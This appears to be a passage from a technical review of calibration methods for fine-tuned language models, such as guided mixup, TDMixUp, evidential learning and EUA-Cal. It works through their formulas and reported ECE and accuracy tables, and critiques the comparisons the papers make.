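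This argument assumes that the temperatures came from SNLI. Park and Caragea say only that they used "development datasets", which could include MNLI's. If so, the calculation would not apply, and the comparison with the standard models would be unfair because their temperatures came from the original domain.

The evidence on the two paraphrase datasets is less clear. If BERT were overconfident on tweets, its average confidence there would be 99.2%, which is surprisingly high for a model trained on soft labels. On QQP, adding label smoothing, which should lower confidence, raised RoBERTa's ECE from 3.41 to 6.56, which would make sense if the model was already underconfident.

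Overconfidence is therefore the more likely explanation for MNLI and HellaSWAG, but the explanation for TwitterPPDB remains uncertain. On MNLI, overconfidence would mean that mixup raised confidence by eight to ten points while accuracy fell. This is consistent with Carratino and colleagues' account, because real inputs lie further from the training average than blends do.

### How guided mixup selects partners

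Guided mixup starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run that measures how easily the model learns each training example. After each pass through the data, the program computes the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. It then averages the margins over all $E$ passes:

$$M^e = z_y^e - \max_{k \ne y} z_k^e, \qquad \text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} M^e.$$

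AUM stands for "area under the margin". Suppose the correct answer to an inference example has logits of 1.2, 2.6 and 3.4 after each of three passes, and the strongest wrong answer has logits of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The margins are 0.3, 2.2 and 3.1, so the AUM, which is their average, is 1.87.

The program splits the training set at the median AUM, which is 3.5 for BERT on SNLI. The example falls in the lower half, which Park and Caragea describe as hard to learn or ambiguous. That description overstates how hard most of these examples are for the model. With three possible answers, a margin of 3.5 corresponds to a confidence of 94% to 97%, and BERT is right on about 90% of SNLI, so it must get most of the lower half right.

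A second training run then blends examples across the two halves. For each example, the program computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, which shows how a small change in each logit would change the loss. It takes the absolute value of each entry:

$$s = \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\right| = |p - y|.$$

Here $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is the label, with 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. Park and Caragea call $s$ a saliency map or signature. The program compares signatures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, and picks the most similar and least similar examples from the other half.

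In the following invented case, example A comes from the hard half and the three candidates come from the easy half. The probabilities are for "implies", "neither" and "contradicts", in that order.

| Example | Correct answer | Probabilities | Signature | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | implies | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | – |
| B | neither | 4%, 95%, 1% | 0.04, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.97 |
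| C | contradicts | 1%, 4%, 95% | 0.01, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.64 |
| D | implies | 95%, 1%, 4% | 0.05, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.82 |

The program pairs A with B as its most similar partner and with C as its most dissimilar one. It blends their sentence vectors and labels as in ordinary mixup. The loss for A combines the original example with both blends:

$$\text{loss} = 0.8\,\ell(\text{A}) + 0.1\,\ell(\text{A with B}) + 0.1\,\ell(\text{A with C}).$$

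Park and Caragea expect that mixing an example with its similar partner will improve calibration in-domain, and that mixing it with its dissimilar partner will help out-of-domain because the blend should resemble unfamiliar text.

### What the pairing rule measures

The signature contains little information about the text. If the correct answer has probability $p_y$, its entry is $1-p_y$, and the entries for the wrong answers add up to the same amount. Cosine similarity ignores the signature's length, and therefore the model's confidence. It depends only on which answer is correct and how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Examples A and B count as similar because the model is uncertain between the same two answers in both, even though their correct answers differ. A and C could contain almost identical sentences and still count as dissimilar.

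With only two answers, even this information disappears. If the correct answer has a probability of 60%, the signature is (0.4, 0.4), and if it has 95%, the signature is (0.05, 0.05). Every signature points in the same direction, so every cosine similarity equals 1. On QQP, all candidates therefore tie as both the most similar and the most dissimilar partner, and rounding errors or the software's tie-breaking decide between them. The split at the median AUM still works, so the rule picks an arbitrary partner from the other half.

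SWAG has four answers, but they are endings listed in an arbitrary order. Two items can have similar signatures just because both list the correct ending second and the most tempting wrong one third, whatever the items are about. Of the three training sets, only SNLI has answers that mean the same thing in every example and enough of them for the signatures to differ.

The code might not follow the printed rule. The paper's text and algorithm both specify the gradient with respect to the logits, and Park's GitHub profile lists a public repository for the method. Some simple variations would not solve the two-class problem. If the code took the gradient with respect to the sentence vector instead, and the output layer were linear, every example's gradient would be a multiple of the same fixed vector, so the absolute values would again all point in the same direction. Keeping the signs would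 only separate examples by their labels. A gradient from further back in the network, such as at the word embeddings, would differ between examples.

### Calibration and accuracy with guided mixup

The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, with and without label smoothing.

| Test set | BERT, guided | BERT, guided with smoothing | RoBERTa, guided | RoBERTa, guided with smoothing |
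|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.29 / 0.77 | 1.85 / 1.05 | 1.34 / 0.63 | 1.28 / 1.02 |
| QQP | 2.05 / 1.02 | 1.70 / 0.95 | 2.47 / 1.41 | 2.18 / 0.84 |
| SWAG | 2.01 / 0.81 | 2.09 / 0.79 | 1.24 / 1.03 | 1.12 / 0.81 |
| MNLI | 2.73 / 3.50 | 2.26 / 1.70 | 1.41 / 1.18 | 1.37 / 1.60 |
| TwitterPPDB | 5.69 / 3.16 | 5.37 / 3.54 | 3.94 / 1.89 | 3.96 / 2.67 |
| HellaSWAG | 5.49 / 4.11 | 4.26 / 3.28 | 2.40 / 2.08 | 1.86 / 1.70 |

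Accuracy, in per cent:

| Test set | BERT, guided | BERT, guided with smoothing | RoBERTa, guided | RoBERTa, guided with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.01 | 90.14 | 91.61 | 91.24 |
| QQP | 90.13 | 90.32 | 89.19 | 89.75 |
| SWAG | 78.94 | 79.26 | 81.47 | 82.69 |
| MNLI | 73.48 | 72.36 | 78.01 | 78.86 |
| TwitterPPDB | 88.04 | 87.62 | 87.13 | 87.63 |
| HellaSWAG | 34.63 | 34.97 | 40.95 | 41.37 |

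Without any other correction, guided mixup lowers average out-of-domain ECE from 9.4 to 4.6 for BERT and from 8.4 to 2.6 for RoBERTa. Five of the six improvements clearly exceed the variation between runs. The exception is RoBERTa on MNLI, where ECE falls from 3.62 to 1.41 with a standard deviation of 1.9. A standard deviation larger than the average suggests that one run was much worse than the rest, for example four runs near 0.6 and one near 4.8.

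With label smoothing added to guided mixup, RoBERTa's out-of-domain ECEs are 1.37, 3.96 and 1.86. Label smoothing alone comes close to the combination in four of the six out-of-domain cases. Its ECE is 2.14 for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, and for BERT it is within 1.5 points of the combination's on all three datasets. For RoBERTa on MNLI and TwitterPPDB, its ECE is much higher, at 4.50 and 8.91. In-domain, label smoothing lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 4.5 points and raises ECE, and guided mixup largely avoids both effects.

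Part of that contrast may come from tuning. Desai and Durrett smoothed every label by 0.1, while Park and Caragea chose from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 for each model and task. For RoBERTa, Park and Caragea used 0.003 on SNLI, which leaves the target at 99.7%. On SWAG they used 0.3, which would make a model severely underconfident if it applied to every example. They describe smoothing the labels while creating the blends. The blends account for only a fifth of the loss, which probably explains why ECE stayed low.

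Park and Caragea's claim that guided mixup causes no loss of accuracy is nearly true, but RoBERTa loses 1.9 points on QQP, or 1.4 with label smoothing. In a rerun by He and colleagues, standard RoBERTa also scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than guided mixup with smoothing on MNLI, SWAG and HellaSWAG.

Temperature scaling alone produces much of the calibration gain. Standard RoBERTa with scaling has a lower ECE than unscaled guided mixup on all three in-domain sets and almost the same ECE on MNLI. Guided mixup helps more on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, where scaling barely helps a standard model.

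### Removing one part at a time

Park and Caragea also trained versions without each part of the method. Each cell gives the ECE of BERT, then RoBERTa, before temperature scaling. The figures for the full method match those reported with label smoothing, so the other versions presumably use label smoothing too.

| Version | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
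| Full method | 1.85 / 1.28 | 1.70 / 2.18 | 2.09 / 1.12 | 2.26 / 1.37 | 5.37 / 3.96 | 4.26 / 1.86 |
| Random halves instead of AUM | 2.74 / 5.18 | 4.43 / 3.59 | 2.15 / 2.31 | 7.74 / 11.29 | 9.08 / 8.09 | 11.45 / 12.46 |
| Random partners from the other half | 2.34 / 2.91 | 5.97 / 0.98 | 4.19 / 1.41 | 9.51 / 4.80 | 6.03 / 6.92 | 7.91 / 6.82 |
| Similar partner only | 0.60 / 2.01 | 1.51 / 2.98 | 4.33 / 2.52 | 4.91 / 6.69 | 8.33 / 5.17 | 12.60 / 11.39 |
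| Dissimilar partner only | 3.76 / 2.69 | 2.88 / 5.14 | 5.58 / 3.10 | 8.38 / 2.01 | 7.67 / 10.43 | 18.91 / 7.87 |

Every part of the method appears essential, since removing any one of them raises ECE in all six out-of-domain cases. Averaged over both models, out-of-domain ECE is 3.2 for the full method, between 7.0 and 10.0 for the reduced versions, and 8.9 for standard fine-tuning.

The two-class problem casts doubt on this reading. If the code follows the printed rule, the full method and the last three versions are nearly the same on QQP, since they all blend each example with arbitrary partners from the other half. Yet their ECEs on QQP range from 1.51 to 5.97 for BERT and from 0.98 to 5.14 for RoBERTa. On TwitterPPDB, where the same trained models are tested, RoBERTa's range from 3.96 to 10.43. Either the code doesn't follow the printed rule, or tie-breaking and chance can produce differences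 of four to six points. If they can, many of the differences on the other datasets are also too small to show that the pairing rule matters. The paper gives no standard deviations for these versions.

The loss weights may also explain guided mixup's advantage over plain mixup. Four fifths of the loss comes from unblended examples with ordinary labels. Even if every partner had a different label, the average target for the leading answer would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 84%, or about 97%. For plain mixup with three balanced classes, the average is 89% if the model trains only on blends. The paper does not say whether its plain mixup runs also included the original examples.

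The version with random partners keeps these weights and the split by AUM, and its average out-of-domain ECE is 7.0, compared with 11.0 for plain mixup with label smoothing. About half of guided mixup's advantage over plain mixup therefore remains without the pairing rule. No version combines the same weights with random partners from the whole training set, which would show the effect of the weights alone.

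### Selecting examples without the gradient rule

Later in 2022, Park and Caragea published a simpler method, TDMixUp, in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models*. They track the probability that BERT gives to each correct answer during a preliminary run. They take the third of the training examples with consistently high probabilities, which they call easy, and the third whose probabilities vary most, which they call ambiguous. They then use AUM to remove easy examples that look mislabelled. One such example pairs a sentence about two wrestlers competing with one about two women shopping and is labelled a contradiction, although both sentences could be true. TDMixUp blends random easy examples with random ambiguous ones and trains on the blends together with the originals.

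The table gives BERT's accuracy and then its ECE, without temperature scaling or label smoothing. Guided mixup's figures come from the earlier paper.

| Training | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all examples | 73.52 / 7.03 | 87.63 / 8.51 | 34.48 / 12.62 |
| Easy and ambiguous examples, no mixup | 73.89 / 3.46 | 87.29 / 8.04 | 34.43 / 9.68 |
| Easy and ambiguous examples, random pairs | 73.22 / 6.89 | 87.23 / 6.53 | 34.43 / 15.87 |
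| TDMixUp | 74.28 / 2.91 | 87.89 / 6.08 | 35.21 / 9.45 |
| Guided mixup | 73.48 / 2.73 | 88.04 / 5.69 | 34.63 / 5.49 |
| Manifold mixup, all examples | 73.22 / 8.06 | 87.58 / 7.68 | 34.86 / 13.56 |
| Kong and colleagues' mixup | 64.90 / 17.75 | 74.51 / 11.83 | 32.51 / 31.61 |

TDMixUp nearly matches guided mixup on MNLI and TwitterPPDB without using gradients, but not on HellaSWAG. On MNLI and HellaSWAG, leaving out a third of the training data gives most of TDMixUp's improvement without any mixup. Blending random pairs from the same selected examples makes calibration worse on both datasets, so pairing easy examples with ambiguous ones seems to matter when examples are blended.

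The reason may be that training only on easy examples makes a model overconfident. When BERT trained only on the easy third of QQP, its accuracy was 63.16% and its ECE was 36.88. It was almost 100% confident on average while being wrong more than a third of the time. Underconfidence could not produce the same ECE, because average confidence would have to be 26% and the minimum with two answers is 50%. Mixing easy examples with ambiguous ones softens the targets that would otherwise encourage this overconfidence.

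The last row reports the out-of-domain test missing from Kong and colleagues' paper, and the results are poor. On TwitterPPDB, accuracy falls by 13 points. On HellaSWAG, the model must be heavily overconfident, with an average confidence of about 64%. These results may not apply to the full method, because Park and Caragea describe only its use of distances between features and do not mention its penalty on confidence far from the training data.

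The manifold mixup figures also differ greatly from those in the guided mixup paper, where BERT had an accuracy of 66.61% and an ECE of 12.92 on MNLI. Both papers use the same data split and mixing parameter and list the same learning rate and maximum number of passes. Neither explains the difference of nearly seven points in accuracy. The newer figures suggest that manifold mixup has little effect on BERT out-of-domain, rather than doing serious harm. The two papers print identical figures for plain mixup, so it has no second measurement.

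Hosseini and Caragea (2022), in *Calibrating Student Models for Emotion-related Tasks*, extended the idea to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. They trained a RoBERTa teacher on random blends of easy and ambiguous examples, then trained a second RoBERTa, the student, on the teacher's output. On three out-of-domain tests of emotion, sentiment and empathy, ECE was 3.1 to 6.7 with standard fine-tuning, 1.9 to 3.1 for the teacher and 1.7 to 2.3 for the student. Plain mixup hardly changed ECE on these tests.

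### The cost of guidance

Guided mixup adds no computation when the model makes predictions, but it roughly doubles the training time because the AUM scores require a preliminary run. The blends add little computation because only the output layer has to process them.

The partner search could take far more computation. As written, the algorithm compares each of SNLI's 549,368 training examples with the 274,684 in the other half, or about 151 billion comparisons per pass. The signatures also change whenever the model's weights do. Park and Caragea fine-tuned all their models in under 24 hours on one graphics processor and say that they blend examples within small batches, so they probably searched only within each batch too. With BERT's batch size of 16, the "most similar" partner would then be the best of about eight candidates.

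For each task, a developer must also choose the mixing parameter, the three loss weights and, if using label smoothing, its strength. Park and Caragea do not say whether they selected the smoothing strength using only in-domain data. If choosing it required labelled text from the new domain, a developer could use that text to fit a temperature.

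## Mixup on an eight-billion-parameter language model

Park and Caragea tested mixup on BERT and RoBERTa. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried it on Llama 3 8B, comparing plain mixup with nine other published methods and one of their own.

The model reads a multiple-choice question and gives each option letter a probability. Xie and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on three sets of science questions: ARC-Challenge (1,119 training questions), ARC-Easy (2,251) and SciQ (11,679). ARC-Challenge contains the school exam questions that simple retrieval and word-association programs get wrong, and ARC-Easy contains the rest. Each result is the average of three runs, and ECE uses 20 bins.

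They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for plain mixup, which they credit to Thulasidasan and colleagues. The larger weight in a blend then averages 90%, and the top target averages about 92% when four answers are equally common. They also tested MIT-A, the version of mixup that keeps the original labels, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

Xie and colleagues do not say, even in their appendix, where in the network they blended the questions. The choice could matter a great deal because the labels are option letters, and option B might be "gravity" in one question and "a lizard" in another. Near the output, the model's representation mainly has to indicate which letter is correct, so a blend of B and C has a clear meaning. At the embedding layer, mixup would blend two unrelated questions word by word.

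### Results on the original datasets

The table gives accuracy and then ECE. It includes two further models of about the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

| Model and dataset | Standard | Plain mixup | MIT-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 81.31 / 17.24 | 79.61 / 10.53 | 81.31 / 6.52 |
| Llama 3, ARC-Easy | 92.81 / 6.54 | 91.88 / 6.16 | 92.75 / 5.87 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 93.40 / 6.42 | 93.67 / 5.84 | 94.73 / 4.47 |
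| Llama 3.1, ARC-Challenge | 81.54 / 17.36 | 80.20 / 12.76 | 80.57 / 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1, ARC-Easy | 92.76 / 6.75 | 92.17 / 6.07 | 92.66 / 5.80 |
| Llama 3.1, SciQ | 94.03 / 5.83 | 95.00 / 4.52 | 94.77 / 4.55 |
| Qwen3, ARC-Challenge | 91.50 / 8.10 | 92.09 / 4.41 | 92.89 / 3.71 |
| Qwen3, ARC-Easy | 97.31 / 2.41 | 97.53 / 1.33 | 97.97 / 1.56 |
| Qwen3, SciQ | 96.27 / 3.64 | 96.63 / 2.91 | 97.07 / 2.61 |

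Plain mixup lowered ECE in all nine cases, whereas it usually raised it for BERT and RoBERTa. The likely reason, as in Zhang and Vaidya's tests, is that these models were more overconfident without mixup. On ARC-Challenge, the standard Llama 3 model had an average confidence of about 98.6% but an accuracy of 81.3%. Mixup lowered accuracy for both Llama models on the two ARC datasets and raised it in the other five cases. MIT-A had a lower ECE than plain mixup in seven cases and higher accuracy in eight.

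### Results on other datasets

Xie and colleagues also took the Llama 3 models trained on ARC-Easy and tested them on three other datasets, including CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday situations.

| Test set | Standard | Label smoothing | Plain mixup | MIT-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.81 / 18.25 | 76.17 / 18.69 | 78.50 / 17.85 | 79.72 / 16.81 |
| SciQ | 92.43 / 6.72 | 90.90 / 4.98 | 91.87 / 6.14 | 91.57 / 6.64 |
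| CommonsenseQA | 72.07 / 25.42 | 72.24 / 21.82 | 71.14 / 23.78 | 73.41 / 21.83 |

Plain mixup barely changed ECE, and accuracy fell by about one point on average. None of its three improvements in ECE clearly exceeds the variation between runs. On ARC-Challenge, the model's average confidence fell by about 1.7 points, but its accuracy fell by 1.3, so most of the gap between confidence and accuracy remained. MIT-A's improvements on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA exceed the variation between runs but are small compared with the remaining error.

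This doesn't show that mixup's benefits disappear in a new domain, because mixup hardly helped the model trained on ARC-Easy even when it was tested on ARC-Easy, where ECE fell from 6.54 to 6.16. Mixup helped the models trained on ARC-Challenge most, but Xie and colleagues do not report how those models performed on other datasets.

Two of the three test sets are also fairly similar to the training data. The standard model trained on ARC-Easy had an ECE of 18.25 on ARC-Challenge, only one point higher than the model trained on ARC-Challenge itself, so the high ECE on that test set comes mostly from its hard questions. CommonsenseQA is the better test of a new domain.

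### Evidential learning

Two of the competing methods replace the softmax function. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, describe how evidential learning turns each output $z_j$ into a positive amount of evidence $e_j$, then computes the probabilities:

$$e_j = \ln(1+\exp(z_j)), \qquad p_j = \frac{e_j+1}{\sum_k (e_k+1)}.$$

Evidential learning makes very high confidence hard to reach. With four options and almost no evidence, each option has a probability of 25%. If one option has evidence of 12 and the others have almost none, its probability is 13/16, or 81%. A probability of 99% requires evidence of 296, and therefore an output of about 296. With softmax, the leading logit would need to exceed the others by only 5.7 to reach 99%.

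The total evidence also gives a separate measure of uncertainty, which is the number of options divided by $\sum_k (e_k+1)$, or 4/16 in the example. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) calls this measure vacuity.

Training minimises the expected squared error of the probabilities and penalises evidence for wrong answers. Li, Rügamer and colleagues argue that this still encourages excessive evidence for the correct answer. Their version, IB-EDL, draws the outputs from normal distributions and penalises those that depart from a standard normal, which keeps the evidence small. The prediction uses the average of several draws, typically 20. IB-EDL adds less than 2% to the computation because only the last step is random.

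### Training towards an early checkpoint

Xie and colleagues' own method, EUA-Cal, uses a copy of the model from before or near the start of fine-tuning, when it is better calibrated. For language models, this is either the pre-trained model or a checkpoint after 5 to 15 training steps. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy} + a\,\text{KL}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + b\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

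Here $p$ is the current prediction and $p^{\text{early}}$ is the early model's prediction for the same question. The second reference, $q$, comes from the early model's hidden features. For each answer letter, the program averages these features over the training questions with that correct answer, giving more weight to questions where the early model assigned the letter a high probability. It then compares each question's features with each average and converts the similarities into probabilities.

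Apart from a constant and an overall scale, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy with a softer target:

$$\frac{y + a\,p^{\text{early}} + b\,q}{1+a+b}.$$

EUA-Cal is therefore a form of label smoothing that depends on the question. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2 and the two references assign the correct answer a probability of 90%, its target is 97%. If they assign it 40%, the target is 83%. Plain mixup softens targets regardless of how difficult the questions are.

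The next table gives accuracy and ECE for Llama 3 with the three methods.

| Training data → test data | Evidential learning | IB-EDL | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge → ARC-Challenge | 80.23 / 11.25 | 81.03 / 3.98 | 80.94 / 3.60 |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Easy | 92.51 / 2.60 | 92.65 / 2.53 | 92.72 / 1.67 |
| SciQ → SciQ | 93.47 / 2.86 | 93.30 / 2.31 | 93.90 / 2.19 |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Challenge | 79.66 / 13.27 | 79.80 / 11.14 | 77.59 / 9.25 |
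| ARC-Easy → SciQ | 92.73 / 2.32 | 92.43 / 3.17 | 92.17 / 2.50 |
| ARC-Easy → CommonsenseQA | 72.54 / 18.40 | 72.18 / 16.05 | 73.11 / 12.48 |

Evidential learning, IB-EDL and EUA-Cal all calibrated the model better than mixup on the new datasets. Their average ECEs were 11.3, 10.1 and 8.1, compared with 15.9 for plain mixup, 15.1 for MIT-A and 16.8 for standard training. However, EUA-Cal lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2.2 points.

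Evidential learning does less well on adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths. On ARC-Challenge, IB-EDL's error is 3.98 with equal-width bins but 9.98 on adaptive ECE, close to plain mixup's 10.86 and above MIT-A's 7.10. Many of IB-EDL's confidences probably lie close together, so overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within one wide bin.

IB-EDL can also make a model underconfident. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3 trained with IB-EDL had an accuracy of 92.18% and an ECE of 8.32, slightly worse than with standard training. That calibration error cannot all be overconfidence, because the average confidence would then exceed 100%.

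Results for ordinary evidential learning also vary between research groups. Xie and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 3's ECE on SciQ from 6.42 to 2.86, but Li, Rügamer and colleagues found that it raised the ECE from 5.74 to 11.13.

### Fine-tuning on answers the model already knows

EUA-Cal relies on the observation that late fine-tuning mostly increases confidence. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training on SciQ, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 93.00% to 93.40%, while its ECE rose from 2.82 to 6.33. The early checkpoint was better calibrated than the final model trained with mixup, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. When Xie and colleagues used a late checkpoint as the reference for EUA-Cal, ECE on ARC-Easy was 6.64, no better than with standard training.

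Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They checked which training questions Llama 3 8B could already answer, then built training sets of equal size with different shares of these known questions. They fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA and tested it on that dataset, ARC-Challenge and a set of mathematics questions. In all three tests, ECE tended to rise with the share of known questions. Calibration worsened even when only one fifth of the training questions were known.

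With only known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Wang, Shi and colleagues found the same effect on ECE in three other models and when they updated all the weights instead of using adapters.

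Known questions are also easy ones, so this finding resembles Park and Caragea's result that BERT became extremely overconfident when trained only on easy examples. Leaving out a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so removing them is not a reliable solution.

Wang, Shi and colleagues instead keep all the questions and penalise confidence only on those the model seems to know, which they identify by a low training loss. After training on OpenBookQA, average ECE on six other test sets was 18.4 with standard training and 9.5 with label smoothing on the known questions. A penalty on low entropy reduced it to 5.1. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

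### Missing comparisons

Xie and colleagues cite the guided mixup paper but did not test the method. Guided mixup trains mostly on unblended examples, and when it does blend, it pairs easy examples with hard ones, so plain mixup's results are weak evidence of how guided mixup would perform on Llama 3. Guided mixup might help especially with known questions, since it would blend many of them with questions the model finds harder.

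The comparison also favoured EUA-Cal, Xie and colleagues' own method. They used one value of $\alpha$ for plain mixup throughout, although earlier image experiments showed that the best value varies by dataset. For EUA-Cal, they chose the checkpoint separately for each model and dataset and selected both penalty weights from a range. The mixup results therefore come from a lightly tuned baseline.

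The language-model tests do not include temperature scaling either. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison for Qwen2-7B. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 13.05 to 4.35, compared with 4.88 for IB-EDL and 12.27 for the Bayesian adapter method BLoB. Averaged over six in-domain datasets, ECE was 8.7 with standard training, 3.2 with temperature scaling and 5.1 with IB-EDL. Two developers of IB-EDL co-wrote the paper, so bias against that method is unlikely.

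Akturk and colleagues lowered the average further, to 2.6, by adding the logits of a smaller fine-tuned model and fitting a separate weight for each model on held-out data. They did not test new domains. When Wang, Shi and colleagues did, temperature scaling lowered average out-of-domain ECE only from 18.4 to 16.3. But their temperature scaling was also weak in-domain, lowering ECE on OpenBookQA from 11.2 to 9.9. Akturk and colleagues more than halved ECE on the same dataset with a different model, from 9.55 to 4.13.

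### Mixup in models that generate text

Mixup can also apply to longer answers, where the model predicts one token at a time. *SFTMix* (2024) divides instruction-tuning examples by whether a reference model is confident on them. It randomly pairs confident examples with unconfident ones, then blends their hidden representations and target tokens at each position. It adds the loss on these blends to the ordinary next-token loss, much as TDMixUp trained BERT on blends alongside the original examples.

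*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The training blended only the images and did not soften the answers. An additional loss trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability with the original image than with the blend, by a margin that grows as less of the original remains in the blend. MergeMix itself uses the model's attention to choose which parts of each image to combine.

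The table gives ECE on four sets of questions about images.

| Training | GQA | POPE | SEED | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.52 | 12.82 | 32.67 | 21.66 |
| Plain image mixup with the additional loss | 6.09 | 12.72 | 33.26 | 21.51 |
| MergeMix | 6.50 | 12.91 | 32.52 | 23.66 |

Calibration improved substantially only on GQA, where accuracy fell by about half a point with either method. Jin and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the additional loss, but the table doesn't include results for blended images without that loss. On SEED, where the model was most poorly calibrated, neither method changed ECE by more than 0.6 points.

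## Both methods compared on the same six datasets

The most direct comparison between Bayesian attention belief networks and mixup comes from He and colleagues (2023), who used RoBERTa-base and also compared standard fine-tuning and several methods meant to preserve what a model learned in pre-training. The table below gives their figures for the existing methods, with accuracy before ECE in each cell. The last column averages ECE over the three out-of-domain sets.

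| Method | In-domain average | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, published | 88.26 / 2.01 | 78.79 / 3.62 | 86.72 / 9.55 | 41.68 / 11.93 | 8.37 |
| Standard, rerun | 89.04 / 2.01 | 79.87 / 4.06 | 86.15 / 10.09 | 42.99 / 8.80 | 7.65 |
| BABN | 88.85 / 1.89 | 79.86 / 2.67 | 87.31 / 9.42 | 43.11 / 9.72 | 7.27 |
| Mixup | 87.89 / 1.53 | 78.86 / 1.37 | 87.63 / 3.96 | 41.37 / 1.86 | 2.40 |

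He and colleagues conclude that BABN generalises better than ordinary attention but has a limited effect on out-of-domain calibration. They find that mixup significantly lowers ECE in-domain and out-of-domain, with accuracy comparable to that of standard fine-tuning.

### How comparable the rows are

He et al. ran only the experiments in the second row themselves and copied the other three rows from earlier papers. All four rows use ten bins and, as far as the papers show, the same test items, but the training settings differ.

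The row labelled "Mixup" contains exactly the figures that Park and Caragea report for guided mixup with label smoothing. In the same paper, plain mixup had an ECE of 16.85 on MNLI, compared with 1.37 here. The table is therefore evidence for one tuned variant, and the row's label could lead readers to expect far too much of plain mixup.

BABN's result depends on which baseline figures are used, most clearly on HellaSWAG, where it beats the published figure but not the rerun. Averaged over the three out-of-domain sets, its ECE is 1.1 points lower than the published baseline's and 0.4 points lower than the rerun's. The claim that BABN generalises better is also weak when it is compared with the rerun, because BABN is 1.2 points more accurate on TwitterPPDB but the two are practically equal on MNLI and HellaSWAG.

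Guided mixup has a much lower out-of-domain ECE than either baseline. Its accuracy is close to the published baseline's on every dataset except QQP, but lower than the rerun's on five of the six. On QQP, guided mixup scores 89.75%, compared with 91.26% for the rerun.

Some of that accuracy gap may come from the training settings. In the rerun, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell steadily during training. The published baseline and the mixup runs kept it constant and also capped gradient size. Mixup might have gained as much from the newer settings as standard fine-tuning apparently did.

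The learning rates also differ without explanation. Desai and Durrett used 0.00002 for BERT and 0.00001 for RoBERTa, and Zhang and colleagues used the same values for BABN. Park and Caragea say they followed Desai and Durrett's settings, but they list the two values the other way round. Either they swapped the numbers in the paper, or they trained their RoBERTa models at twice the learning rate of the other RoBERTa models in the table.

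### The case that fine-tuning destroys calibrated features

He et al. explain overconfidence differently from the work behind BABN and mixup. They argue that RoBERTa already handles uncertainty well after pre-training, but that fine-tuning overwrites the internal features responsible, a kind of loss called catastrophic forgetting.

To test the first half of the argument, they measured how well the pre-trained model's confidence matched its accuracy at its original task, predicting hidden tokens. They hid 15%, 30% or 50% of the tokens in each text. The next table compares the ECE at 15% and 50% with that of the fine-tuned classifier from the rerun.

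| Text | Pre-trained, 15% hidden | Pre-trained, 50% hidden | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.99 | 5.80 | 2.21 |
| QQP | 4.23 | 6.19 | 2.44 |
| SWAG | 5.67 | 6.88 | 1.38 |
| MNLI | 2.68 | 5.65 | 4.06 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.52 | 10.12 | 10.09 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.18 | 4.82 | 8.80 |
| WikiText-103 | 3.89 | 4.30 | – |

WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, which were part of RoBERTa's pre-training data. The model is about as well calibrated on most of the other texts as on WikiText-103, but on tweets its ECE is 7.52 even when only 15% of the tokens are hidden. Hiding half the tokens raises its ECE by less than three points on every dataset.

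The two columns measure different tasks, which limits the comparison with the classifier. Predicting a hidden word means choosing among about 50,000 tokens, while detecting a paraphrase means choosing between two answers. The pre-trained model has no output layer for paraphrases, so fine-tuning cannot have ruined a well-calibrated paraphrase detector and at most destroyed features that could have helped to build one.

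He et al. then examined how fine-tuning on QQP changes the model's internal representations. They used t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together. Texts from different sources formed separate groups before fine-tuning, but the groups were much harder to tell apart afterwards. This fits their account, since a model that cannot distinguish tweets from Quora questions has no basis for being less confident about tweets. But ignoring differences between sources that don't affect the answer may also be what helps a classifier generalise well.

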